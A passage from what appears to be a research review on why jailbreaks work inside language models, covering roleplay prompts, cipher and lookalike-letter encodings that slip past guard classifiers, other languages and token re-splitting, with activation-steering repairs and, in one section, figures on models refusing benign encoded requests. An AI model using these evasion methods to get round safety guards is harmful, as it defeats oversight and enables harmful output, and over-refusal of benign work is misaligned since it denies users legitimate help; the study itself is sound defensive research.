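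Both members of a pair sit in the same roleplay, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what the roleplay adds to each. Let $r$ be the mean activation for plain harmful requests minus the mean for their benign counterparts, and let $\delta$ be the same difference inside the roleplay. The score is how much of the plain contrast survives along its original direction:

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

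A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as without roleplay, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. Chowdhury and colleagues call this score harmfulness retention when it is measured over the tokens of the request, and refusal transfer when it is measured over the template tokens that introduce the answer.

The table gives both scores, averaged over the last quarter of the layers, separately for requests where roleplay reversed a refusal and requests that the model still refused. Qwen 3 refused nothing under roleplay, so it has no second group.

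| Model and benchmark | Retention, refusal reversed | Retention, refusal held | Transfer, refusal reversed | Transfer, refusal held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, AdvBench | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3 14B, AdvBench | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
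| Gemma 2 9B, HarmBench | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, HarmBench | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 3 14B, HarmBench | 0.88 | – | 0.09 | – |

Retention is about the same for successful and failed jailbreaks, though slightly higher for successful ones in Gemma and Qwen 2.5. Transfer is low for both, but lower for successful ones. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. They also found it in Llama 3.1 70B and with automatically generated roleplay prompts.

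Some of these averages include very small groups. In the military roleplay on AdvBench, Llama still refused only five requests and stopped refusing 452. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with one shared reference contrast and left out roleplays with few retained refusals. Transfer was still higher when the model kept refusing, in all three models and on both benchmarks.

For Llama and Qwen, the plain prompts also included a short system message (a standing instruction placed before the user's turn), which the roleplay prompts lacked. Losing that message could explain some of the change in those models. Gemma shows the same pattern, though neither set of its prompts had a system message because its template does not accept one.

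### What the two scores measure

A harmful request and its benign counterpart contain different words, so high retention may partly reflect vocabulary rather than recognition of harm, especially since the score averages over every token of the request. Transfer doesn't have this problem because it is measured at the template tokens, which are identical in all prompts.

Like other directions measured at the start of the answer, transfer uses a reference contrast that mixes harm with the coming refusal. A low score when the model complies is therefore partly built into the measure. It is less obvious why the model still refuses some requests when, on average, less than a third of the contrast for plain requests remains.

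Low transfer could also mean that the contrast has moved to another direction, which would look like re-encoding. Suppose $r$ = (2, 0). If roleplay changes the contrast to (0.2, 0.4), the score is 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.1, and the contrast has shrunk to 22% of its former length. If roleplay changes it to (0.2, 1.99), the score is again 0.1, but the contrast has changed direction without shrinking.

Chowdhury and colleagues separated the two effects by measuring the contrast's length and angle. On AdvBench, the contrast at the start of the answer shrank to between 17% and 29% of its length on plain requests across the four models, while at the request it kept at least 88%. The remaining contrast had also turned, and its cosine similarity to the original was only 0.29 to 0.53. The contrast shrank more when the refusal was reversed than when it was retained in all 20 comparisons, but it turned further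 in only 13.

Shrinkage is therefore the more consistent change, which is evidence against simple re-encoding at the start of the answer. Roleplay could still re-encode the harm in a different direction for each request, in which case the average over many requests would shrink even though each activation still carried the information. Qwen 3's results are closer to re-encoding when it reasons before answering. Its contrast kept 38% of its length on AdvBench and 46% on HarmBench, but pointed in a nearly unrelated direction, with similarities of 0.14 and 0.08.

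### Adding one part of the roleplay at a time

Each roleplay has three parts: a persona before the request, a scenario that frames it, and task and output instructions after it. Chowdhury and colleagues tested all eight combinations on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests, this time with the same system-message policy for each. The table shows averages over Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5.

| Parts present | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
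|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Each part has little effect on its own. Scenario and instructions raise compliance by 5.4 and 12.5 points separately but by 51.9 points together. A researcher who tested only a persona would conclude that roleplay hardly matters. The rows with 23.6% and 23.7% refusal differ by 15 points in compliance. Some answers were neither refusals nor useful to an attacker, so a drop in refusals does not precisely measure harm.

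In an expanded set that included Qwen 3, the automatic judge marked about 16% of the answers as uncertain. Relabelling these answers and the ones judged neither refusal nor compliance could change the size of the interaction and, in the worst case, reverse its sign. Even then, scenario and instructions would each still raise compliance when the other is present.

This experiment's compliance rates are better evidence against drift at the request than the retention scores are. The instructions come after the request, so they cannot change the activations at the request's tokens. Adding them to the scenario still raised harmful compliance from 19.3% to 65.8%, and drift at those tokens cannot explain any of that rise. The model could still represent the whole prompt as less harmful at later tokens, where activations can depend on both the request and the instructions.

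### Restoring refusal at the answer start

To test whether the weakened contrast matters, Chowdhury and colleagues tried to repair it. They took harmful requests that roleplay had got past the model and added the missing contrast, $r - \delta$, to every answer-start activation in one layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(r-\delta)$$

The best settings raised Llama's refusal rate to 100% under all four roleplays on both benchmarks, Gemma's to between 76% and 100%, and Qwen 2.5's to between 71% and 100%. The opposite edit, which removed or reversed the harmful–benign contrast in plain requests, stopped up to 96.8% of refusals. Activations at the start of the answer therefore influence whether the model refuses.

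These percentages are harder to interpret than they look. A strength of $\alpha$ = 1 restores the average contrast to its level for plain requests, but the best settings used strengths from 1.5 to 3, which overshoot that level. If a tenth of the original contrast survives, for example, a strength of 2 raises it to 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.9 times the original. The researchers also chose the directions, layers and strengths on the same requests they used to measure the effect, and they describe this stage as exploratory.

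Qwen 3's transfer scores were almost the same under the red-team and military roleplays, at 0.057 and 0.045. However, restoring the contrast raised refusal by 99.2 points under the red-team roleplay and by at most 0.2 points under the military one. A low transfer score evidently does not establish that this repair will restore refusal.

Refusal can also return for reasons unrelated to harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied forced answer openings. It replaced the activation at the start of the answer with the average activation for harmful prompts, and refusal rose to 100%. But the average for benign prompts had the same effect at every layer, because either edit disrupted the forced opening and let the model refuse again. Adding a contrast changes the activation less than replacing it entirely, but a repair test still needs a similar control using benign prompts.

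Chowdhury and colleagues did check benign requests in a related experiment. For each part of the roleplay, they computed the average answer-start activation for harmful requests with and without that part, then shifted activations towards the average without it. When they undid the scenario in this way, with the instructions present and no persona, the results were:

| Model | Change in harmful compliance on harmful requests | Change in refusal on benign requests |
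|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −54.5 points | +33.5 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −71.7 points | +87.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −36.5 points | +13.9 points |
| Qwen 3 14B | −13.2 points | +0.3 points |

In Gemma, the edit made the model refuse nearly everything. Like Ball and colleagues' harmfulness direction, it would tend to stop a jailbreak regardless of why the jailbreak worked. In Qwen, the edit was more selective but also had a smaller effect on harmful requests. Similar edits had little effect in Qwen 3 when a persona was present, although the full roleplay still produced harmful answers.

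### From influential heads to a pathway

Chowdhury and colleagues looked for the components behind these effects in Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the same request with and without the scenario, recorded each attention head's output at the start of the answer, and copied outputs from the run without the scenario into the run with it. Replacing the outputs of three heads in layer 15 reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points on 258 requests and raised refusal by 62.8. They also tested three random groups of heads in the same layer. Replacing the outputs of two groups did not reduce compliance, while replacing those of the third, which included one of the selected heads, reduced it by 37.2 points.

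Copying changed the refusal rate for benign requests by only 0.4 points, probably because each request received outputs from its own run without the scenario. The earlier edit added the same vector, computed from harmful requests, to both harmful and benign prompts. This makes the head result much better evidence that the scenario weakens a signal specific to harmful requests. The benign check is still weak, because 57.4% of the benign answers in this roleplay were already repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant before the edit.

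For the instructions after the request, the largest effect came from replacing the output of the layer 10 MLP with its output from a prompt without those instructions, which reduced harmful compliance by 33.3 points. Doing the same for three heads in layer 12 reduced it by 29.5 points. Copying outputs in the other direction had less effect, so these components can help undo the jailbreak but are not enough to recreate it. Inserting the scenario's head outputs into a prompt without the scenario raised compliance by 20.5 points, and the corresponding insertion for the instructions raised it by 1.2 points.

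The researchers could not establish what the components do or which later components depend on them. The layer 15 heads seemed to respond to whether the prompt asked the model to carry out an activity or to analyse it, but rewording the request for analysis also changed compliance, by −12.5 points in one case and +25.0 in another. To test for a pathway, the researchers replaced an early component's output and held a later one at its original value. If the effect travels through the later component, holding it fixed should weaken the effect. Holding the layer 15 MLP fixed reduced the scenario effect from 40.6 to 28.1 points, but holding a control MLP in layer 16 fixed reduced it by the same amount.

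In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) found signs of such a pathway outside roleplay. Using pairs of plain prompts that differ in one harmful word, they identified detection heads, which attend to that word, and refusal heads, which write refusal into the answer. Copying only the detection heads' output from the neutral prompt into the harmful one removed 20% to 35% of the difference in the refusal heads' activity between the two prompts in five models, but only 0.7% in the sixth, Llama 3 8B. Chu and colleagues suggest that the pathway in that model is more diffuse or partly bypassed. This may also be why Chowdhury and colleagues could not isolate a pathway in Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative.

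The results in *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) would also fit a diffuse pathway. Human annotators counted 33 refusals in 33 answers from the unedited Phi-4-mini. They counted 32 after an intervention on the attention head that seems to start the refusal process, and only eight after an intervention on ten heads spread across layers. If many heads carry the signal, holding one later component fixed would change little, even if that component belongs to the pathway.

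Detecting harm and triggering refusal may be split between attention and MLPs rather than between two sets of heads. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared 18 base models with their chat versions. Attention carried information about harm even in the base models, while in the chat models mostly the MLPs turned this information into refusal. Editing early attention shifted the refusal signal, and restoring the original output of the later MLPs substantially weakened that shift. Chowdhury and colleagues looked for this kind of dependence under roleplay and did not find it.

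Chowdhury and colleagues may also have measured too few positions. According to *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026), the model builds refusal most actively at the token just after the key harmful phrase. The signal could therefore start to weaken within the request or in the instructions that follow it. An average over the whole request could hide weakening within it, and neither score covers the instructions.

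Roleplay is therefore unlikely to erase the harmful intent completely. The evidence best fits unenforced recognition, in which the model recognizes the harm but does not refuse. The roleplay instructions raise compliance without changing the request's activations, which still distinguish harmful requests from benign ones. But the experiments do not distinguish distraction from direct suppression. Heads in layer 15 might pass on less information about harm because they attend to the scenario instead of the request, or they might attend to the request as usual but write a different output. Comparing where those heads attend with and without the scenario would test this directly.

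### The smallest edit that restores refusal

Averages over hundreds of requests can hide differences between jailbreaks. Kumar and Ahuja's method, LOCA, explains one successful jailbreak at a time. It compares the jailbreak with the plain request that the model refused, then looks for a short list of changes that make the model start its answer as it did for the plain request. Each change affects one feature at one token.

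The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation by combining a few directions from a very large set. Many of these directions have a recognisable meaning, which researchers infer from the texts that activate them most strongly.

LOCA first has to match tokens in the jailbreak to tokens in the plain request, since the jailbreak may be many times longer. The template tokens match one to one. For the rest, LOCA repeats or skips activations from the plain request until their number equals the number of jailbreak tokens. If the request has 10 tokens and the jailbreak has 200, each activation from the request serves as the reference for about 20 tokens of the jailbreak.

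The method then ranks every possible change by how much it should move the model's first output token towards the refusal. It measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical. For token $i$ and feature direction $v$, the predicted change in the gap is:

$$d(i,v)=\left[\nabla_{h_i}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{plain}}\,\|\,p_{\text{jailbreak}})\cdot v\right]\;\left[(h^{\text{plain}}_{m(i)}-h_i)\cdot v\right]$$

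Here $h_i$ is the jailbreak's activation at token $i$, and $h^{\text{plain}}_{m(i)}$ is the matching activation from the plain request. The first bracket is the rate at which the gap changes as the jailbreak's activation moves along the feature. The second is how far that activation has to move to match the plain request. If the rate is −0.8 and the distance is 1.5, the predicted change in the gap is −0.8 × 1.5 = −1.2.

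LOCA makes the change with the largest predicted fall and leaves the rest of that activation alone. It then recalculates the ranking before choosing the next change, because one change can make another redundant. The method performed worse when Kumar and Ahuja ranked all the changes once at the start or averaged the rates over tokens.

They tested it on jailbreaks from Kirch and colleagues' collection of 35 attack methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, six to eight changes in early layers were enough on average. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine, Qwen 3 8B ten and Gemma 2 2B twelve, all in later layers than in Llama. Two earlier methods, adapted for comparison, often failed after 20 changes. Steering methods that add a refusal direction usually edit every token of the prompt, so changing a few single features is a much smaller intervention.

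### Where the edits fall, and what they restore

In layer 3 of Llama, most of the chosen changes were to tokens of the user's prompt. By layer 7 there was no strong preference, and by layer 15 most were to template tokens, though some were still to punctuation marks in the prompt. Gemma 2 2B showed a similar shift. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the user's tokens mostly determine the refusal signal in early layers and that the template tokens matter more later. They also report a shift from words to punctuation, but this is partly because they count every template token as punctuation.

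The shift is consistent with a relay from the request to the start of the answer, but it would also appear if the signal had not weakened along the way. A change to a request token can affect the first word of the answer only if attention in later layers carries it there. At layer 15, fewer layers remain to do that, so edits at the template tokens have more effect regardless of what the jailbreak has done. LOCA selects places where an edit is effective, which may not be where the jailbreak weakened the signal.

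Kumar and Ahuja closely examined one AutoDAN prompt that got Llama to explain how to acquire firearms illegally. Two changes in layer 11 restored refusal. One, at the word "assistant" in the chat template, strengthened a feature that normally responds to harmful requests. The other, at a punctuation mark in the prompt, weakened a feature for programming requests. They infer that the jailbreak had suppressed a concept linked to harmful prompts and made the request resemble a harmless one about code.

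That reading is plausible at layer 11 but much less so at layer 3, where LOCA needed five changes to make the model refuse. The first weakened a feature with no clear meaning, and two others weakened one that responds to full stops in texts about chemical companies. The model refused only after the last change, even though that change strengthened a feature for generally harmless questions. The researchers say they have probably misunderstood that feature.

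LOCA also defines refusal narrowly, counting it as restored when the first output token matches the one from the plain request. In 10% of eligible Llama pairs, the responses to the refused request and the successful jailbreak already began with the same word. For example, a plain request may produce "I cannot", while a jailbreak that asks for several pieces of writing produces the Roman numeral "I" as a heading. The method then has almost no gap to close and cannot restore the refusal. The average of six changes applies only to the first token. When Kumar and Ahuja judged complete answers for 50 Llama jailbreaks, LOCA still outperformed the other methods, but only after all 20 changes.

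LOCA provides less direct evidence about what happens to harmful intent than its precision suggests. It copies values from the plain request, so it could succeed whether the jailbreak had erased that intent, moved it or left it unused. To demonstrate re-encoding, an experiment would have to take the missing value from elsewhere in the jailbreak's own activations.

In Llama, changes in early layers, most of them at the user's tokens, were enough to restore the opening of a refusal. If these jailbreaks completely blocked the route from the request to refusal, strengthening features at those tokens should not help. Some route must therefore still work, at least when the signal entering it is strong enough.

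It is unclear what those changes restore, because LOCA worked about as well when Kumar and Ahuja paired each token of the jailbreak with a random token from the plain request. They suggest that most tokens of a harmful request carry a similar safety signal, so any of them can serve as the source. If so, LOCA restores a general signal that the request is unsafe, and the jailbreak may not have changed how the model understood individual words.

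## Is disguised or encoded content lost, or read and not acted on?

Roleplay leaves the request in ordinary words, which the model can easily read. A cipher, another language or a code word changes the text itself, so the model may never work out what the user wants, and the harmful intent could be lost. Probes are also harder to trust here, because one trained on plain requests may miss the same meaning in encoded text or respond to something other than meaning. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, published in September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out both errors.

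### Four outcomes for an encoded prompt

The researchers studied two content guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which are classifiers that screen prompts. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 benign ones on matching topics, and put each into 19 encodings. Twelve were ciphers and character codes such as Base64 and Morse, two reversed the order of the characters or the words, and five changed only the surface of the text, for example by using lookalike letters from other alphabets or adding invisible "zero-width" characters. A short wrapper around the encoded text named the encoding.

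For each guard, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe on the plain prompts and applied it unchanged to the encoded ones. A probe trained on encoded prompts could have succeeded by learning any difference between the two sets of strings. They took the guard's verdict from the same run, so each prompt falls into one of four cells:

| | Guard blocks the prompt | Guard lets it through |
|---|---|---|
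| Probe detects harm | Blocked on content | Decoded but not blocked |
| Probe detects no harm | Blocked without decoding | Never decoded |

"Decoded but not blocked" describes unenforced recognition in a guard. "Never decoded" corresponds to lost intent, although a probe trained on plain text could also misclassify re-encoded intent as "never decoded".

The researchers scored the probes with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. They used the best of 64 combinations of layer and position and accounted for that choice in their significance tests.

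### How the controls shrank the result

An ordinary significance test shuffles the labels "harmful" and "benign" many times and checks whether the probe does better with the real labels. On this test, Llama Guard seemed to represent harm in 17 of the 19 encodings and WildGuard in 12. Each further check removed some of them:

| Check added | Encodings left, Llama Guard 3 | Encodings left, WildGuard |
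|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | 17 | 12 |
| Matching for length | 6 | 7 |
| Floor from unreadable encodings | 4 | 4 |
| Held-out prompts | 3 | 4 |
| Benign prompts in the same wrapper | 3 | 3 |

Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the base models for Llama Guard and WildGuard, to write out the encoded requests in plain text. Llama failed every time on 12 encodings, and Mistral on 14. If a guard cannot read what its base model cannot, at least ten of Llama Guard's 17 positives among the first results were false, as were at least seven of WildGuard's 12.

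Length explained much of the problem. The harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the benign ones 74, and longer prompts generally produce longer encoded strings. Length alone separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.65. The stricter test therefore shuffles labels only among prompts of similar length. This preserves the length difference in the shuffled data, so a probe that detects only length will not outperform the shuffled baseline.

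The unreadable encodings also served as a baseline, because anything a probe detects in them cannot be decoded content. Zhang and colleagues therefore required other encodings to score more than two standard deviations above the average for the unreadable ones. This ruled out their most striking early result, in which Llama Guard seemed to decode 77 of the 100 harmful prompts under a Caesar shift, a cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet, and let all of them through. Its base model could not decode any of them. A faulty probe can show a high rate of decoding with no blocking whenever a guard lets everything through, so that pattern alone does not show that the guard recognized harmful content and failed to act on it.

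The probe could also score an encoded prompt correctly without detecting harm, by recognising it as a prompt it had seen in plain form during training. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on half of the plain prompts and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, averaging over 200 random splits. The highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845. The floor did not reveal this problem because a probe can recognise a prompt only if the guard decodes enough of it, and the floor came from encodings where the guards presumably decoded nothing.

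A guard might block a prompt only because it looks strange, so its verdicts also need controls. Zhang and colleagues ran benign prompts through each encoding and also put plain benign text in each wrapper. In one encoding, which adds marks to the letters, WildGuard blocked 25 of the 100 harmful prompts but 44 of the 100 plain benign prompts in the same wrapper. Its blocking there is little evidence that it responded to the content, so the researchers discarded the encoding. The discarded encoding had shown the largest remaining failure, with 56 harmful prompts apparently decoded and let through.

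### What is left after the controls

Three encodings remained for each guard. Reversed word order leaves every word intact and served only as a comparison. With lookalike letters, the number of prompts decoded but not blocked was not clearly above zero. With zero-width text, the third encoding, Llama Guard decoded but did not block about 8 prompts per 100, and WildGuard about 7. Before the researchers held out prompts, the counts were 17 and 23.

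Even these counts are less reliable than they look. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a probe's threshold does not carry over from one dataset to another, and that its harm probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. Zhang and colleagues set a new threshold for each encoding and counted a prompt as decoded if it scored above three quarters of the benign prompts, so a quarter of the benign prompts also count as decoded.

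Llama Guard let 17 of the harmful zero-width prompts through and WildGuard 29. Even if the probe scored these prompts as no more harmful than benign ones, it would still count about 4 of Llama Guard's and 7 of WildGuard's as decoded. WildGuard's actual count is no higher than that, and Llama Guard's is twice as high but ranged from 2 to 16 across the random splits. Zhang and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds because a probe misses some decoded prompts that it was not trained on, but false positives inflate the counts.

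There is better evidence that the guards represent harm across zero-width prompts as a whole. Both probes had an AUROC of about 0.77, above floors of 0.71 and 0.66, and the guards blocked most of the harmful prompts. It is still doubtful whether the guards represented harm in the prompts they let through. The study also did not intervene on the activations, so it could not establish whether the guards' verdicts depend on the information the probes detected.

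For ciphers and character codes, the guards blocked at most 2% of harmful prompts, and none of the probe results passed the checks. Zhang and colleagues call these cases unmeasured because a linear probe at two positions could miss content that the guard represents in another form. The base models failed to write out many of these prompts, which is some evidence that the content was lost. But a model may recognise the subject of a text that it cannot transcribe, so the guards may still have decoded some of the content.

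The guard and the model that answers are separate, and a jailbreak succeeds only if the answering model can read the request. If neither can read a cipher, the prompt passes the guard but produces no useful answer. Results from one guard may not apply to another. Llama Guard blocked 85 of the 100 harmful prompts written in full-width letters, a wider form of the ordinary alphabet, while WildGuard blocked none.

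### When a model refuses everything encoded

A companion paper tested four chat models directly. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, used the same 100 harmful and 100 benign requests in plain text, in plain text with the wrapper, and in lookalike letters with the wrapper. Their main measure is the harm gap:

$$\text{harm gap} = \text{refusal rate on harmful requests} - \text{refusal rate on benign requests}$$

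A model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both have a gap of zero. The table's results are in percentages and percentage points.

| Model | Harmful refused, encoded | Benign refused, encoded | Gap, plain | Gap, wrapper only | Gap, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 99 | 83 | 16 | −1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88 | 33 | 82 | 80 | 55 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 93 | 50 | 80 | 52 | 43 |
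| Mistral 7B | 91 | 64 | 36 | 48 | 27 |

Judged only on harmful requests, all four models look safe and roughly alike. But Llama refused encoded benign requests as often as harmful ones, so its refusals no longer depended on harm. Most of this change came from the wrapper, which raised Llama's refusal rate on readable benign text from 10% to 83%. In Qwen, the wrapper had almost no effect, and the lookalike letters caused the loss.

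When Zhang, Xu and colleagues asked the four models to write out the lookalike text in ordinary letters, the models succeeded on 88% to 98% of the harmful requests, so Llama's behaviour does not mean that it could not read them. Llama also read a second encoding, the Unicode bold alphabet, but its gap there was 18 points, so the total collapse is specific to one combination of model and encoding.

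Part of the apparent caution could be a failure to answer, because the automatic judge counted an answer as a refusal even if it only repeated the request or was irrelevant to it. By weighted estimate, two other language models classed 49% and 63% of the study's refusals as answers of this kind. Leaving out repetitions barely changed Llama's gap for lookalike letters, but irrelevant answers were still counted as refusals.

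*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* also tested whether the models had lost the information that a request was harmful or had stopped using it. A probe trained on plain prompts separated encoded harmful and benign requests almost perfectly in all four models, but the researchers withdrew this result because the probe had been recognising individual prompts. On held-out prompts, its AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.81, lower than on plain text. This hints that the models could read the words but represented the harm less clearly. The question remains open because the test used 100 requests of each kind and no intervention.

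Tülu 3's developers released versions from three successive stages of training after pretraining, which makes it possible to test mismatched generalisation, Wei and colleagues' idea that safety training does not extend to unusual forms of text. From the first stage to the last, the harm gap rose from 55 to 80 points on plain requests and from 20 to 46 points on lookalike text. The training did extend to encoded requests, but their harm gap stayed about 35 points smaller. Refusals of harmful encoded requests fell from 99% to 94% over the same stages, so the improvement would not have shown up in a test without benign requests.

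### Models that have learned the cipher

Researchers can test how a model represents harm in encoded text only if the model can decode it. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) therefore taught Llama 3.1 8B five encodings by fine-tuning it on encoded everyday conversations and explanations of the encoding rules. An existing probe for requests about biological harm then became reliable on encoded text without retraining.

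The obfuscation account predicts this result for a disguise that the model cannot undo. The harm reading was poor because the model had not understood the request, and it recovered when the model learned to read the disguised text. The result also counts against re-encoding in this model, since the decoded meaning appeared where the old probe could detect it. However, a better harm reading does not guarantee a refusal.

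Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues reached a different result in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025). They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B to read a cipher and answer harmful requests in it, then trained a single probe on activations from several of these copies and from models fine-tuned for benign purposes. The probe detected every harmful request in the four ciphers included in its training data and 96.8% to 99.5% of those in three others. A probe trained only on plain text did much worse on unfamiliar ciphers, but adding one family of ciphers to its training data greatly improved its performance.

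One explanation is that these models represented encoded harm partly along directions that the plain-text probe did not measure. Their training could have caused this, because they had learned to comply with harmful requests in cipher, whereas the model in *Segment-Level Coherence* had learned from ordinary conversations. Similarly, the near-zero harm reading that Chua and colleagues found for code attacks may have missed harm that the model represented along other directions.

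But every encoded request that Youstra and colleagues tested on the cipher-trained models was harmful, so a probe could have scored almost perfectly by detecting that the text was encoded. Adding a cipher to the training data would have taught the probe to do that. Without harmless encoded requests, it is impossible to tell whether the probe was responding to the harm or to the encoding. The same problem arose with the chat models that refused everything encoded.

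The same problem affects their finding that the model represents harm along many directions. After training a probe, they removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process. Accuracy stayed almost perfect for the first 100 directions and above chance until about 300. If the probes were detecting encoded text, those directions may represent the text's form instead of its harm. But the directions do seem to affect safety behaviour. In the researchers' examples, steering the model along some of them made it comply with a harmful request about hacking without noticeably changing its answer to a harmless question about cybersecurity. With so many directions, a low reading along any one would be poor evidence that the model had lost the harmful intent.

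### Requests in other languages

Translation disguises a request only if the model's safety training does not extend to the other language. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful requests from English into 13 other languages. Removing the refusal direction computed from English made models comply far more often in every language. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai had a similar effect. The models therefore do not use a separate refusal direction for each language. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B cut harmful compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%.

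The failure must then lie in whatever activates that direction. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups are compact and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Language | Harmful compliance | Silhouette score |
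|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |

English has the clearest separation and the lowest compliance, but Yoruba has the second-clearest separation and by far the highest compliance. The separation score therefore does not explain why Llama refuses in German but not in Yoruba. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group that still lies close to the harmless ones. The score also comes from template tokens after the request, where poor separation may reflect a weak refusal signal even if the model registered the harm earlier. Wang, Wang and colleagues describe their analysis as downstream of recognising harm.

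*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) applied a probe trained on English prompts, unchanged, to other languages in Qwen 2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. The harm reading was weaker in languages with less training data, but this showed only when the harmless prompts closely resembled the harmful ones. The paper describes the probe as a measure of harmfulness, but the probe reads the activation at the last token of the whole prompt, including the template. Zhao and colleagues found that activations there grouped by whether the model refused. The probe's results, like the silhouette scores, could therefore reflect a failure to recognize harm or a failure to refuse.

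### Meaning that arrives late

Some disguises use ordinary words whose hidden meaning the model must infer from context. Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Representation Hijacking*, found that a disguised word can read as benign in early layers and harmful in later ones. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICO*, found that such attacks succeed more often when the model recovers more of the hidden meaning.

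A model cannot answer the original question without recovering its meaning, except by luck, so some link between recovery and jailbreak success is almost guaranteed. That link is still strong evidence against the idea that these jailbreaks work because the model loses the meaning.

The model may fail to refuse because the hidden meaning forms only after the middle layers, too late to trigger refusal. This would be re-encoding by layer. Timing alone does not prove it, because the late meaning might also be weaker than that of a plain request. A stronger test would be to copy the disguised word's activation from a late layer to the same word in an earlier layer and check whether the model then refuses. This test would need a control that makes the same edit with a harmless hidden meaning, since moving activations between layers could itself disrupt the answer.

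### The same text divided differently

All of these disguises change the text, so any change in the activations could reflect a change in how the model interprets the request. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, removed this ambiguity by keeping every character the same and changing only how the text is split into tokens. Software normally splits a given text in one standard way. "Kitchen", for example, might be a single token, but the same letters could also be given to the model as "kit" and "chen".

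In OLMo 2 7B, none of the test requests produced an unsafe answer when the text was divided into tokens in the standard way. Random divisions that added 21 to 40 tokens produced unsafe answers in 23% of attempts, and an automatic search for divisions that led to harmful compliance raised the rate to 40%. The wording of the requests stayed the same throughout, so it cannot explain the difference.

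Wolf and colleagues trained two probes on the last template token of normally divided prompts. One separated harmful requests from benign ones, and the other sorted harmful requests into six topics. They then tested both on 63 other harmful requests:

| Division of the text | Classified as harmful | Topic correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 76% |
| Random, with as many extra tokens as the searched division | 60% | 57% |
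| Found by the search | 32% | 59% |

Random division lowered both the harmful–benign reading and the topic reading, so the model probably understood the text less well. The searched divisions lowered the harmful–benign reading by another 29 points but left the topic reading about the same as random division did. Always guessing the largest topic would be right 35% of the time, so the model still represented much of the subject.

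It is less certain whether that signal represents harm or refusal. Wolf and colleagues call their classifier a refusal probe because it reads the position associated with refusal. The search looked for divisions that made the model comply, so some drop in a refusal reading was expected. The 32% also covers only harmful requests, giving the share that stayed on the harmful side of a boundary fixed in advance. If the new divisions moved benign requests in the same direction, a different boundary might still separate the two groups.

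An intervention showed that the later steps of refusal still worked. For 80 requests that had produced unsafe answers after the search, the researchers added a refusal direction from the end of the prompt onwards. The model then refused 79% of them, and unsafe answers fell to 5%. A random direction of the same length left unsafe answers at 92.5%. The searched divisions evidently failed to activate refusal, but the intervention cannot show why. A harm probe at the end of the request would help to show whether the model missed the harm or recognised it without activating refusal.

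Wolf and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to respond to every division as it had responded to the standard one. One version of this consistency training minimises

$$D=\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid t_{\text{standard}},y_{<j})\,\middle\|\,\pi_{\text{trained}}(\cdot\mid t_{\text{other}},y_{<j})\right)$$

Here $y$ is an answer that the original model wrote to the prompt under the standard division, and $y_{<j}$ is the part before token $j$. At each token, the loss compares the original model's probabilities under the standard division with the trained model's probabilities under a different division. The training needs no safety labels because the original model's behaviour is the target. Training reduced the search's success rate from 40% to 2%. Without retraining, the original probe classified 92% of the attacked requests as harmful, so the signal had returned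 along its old direction.

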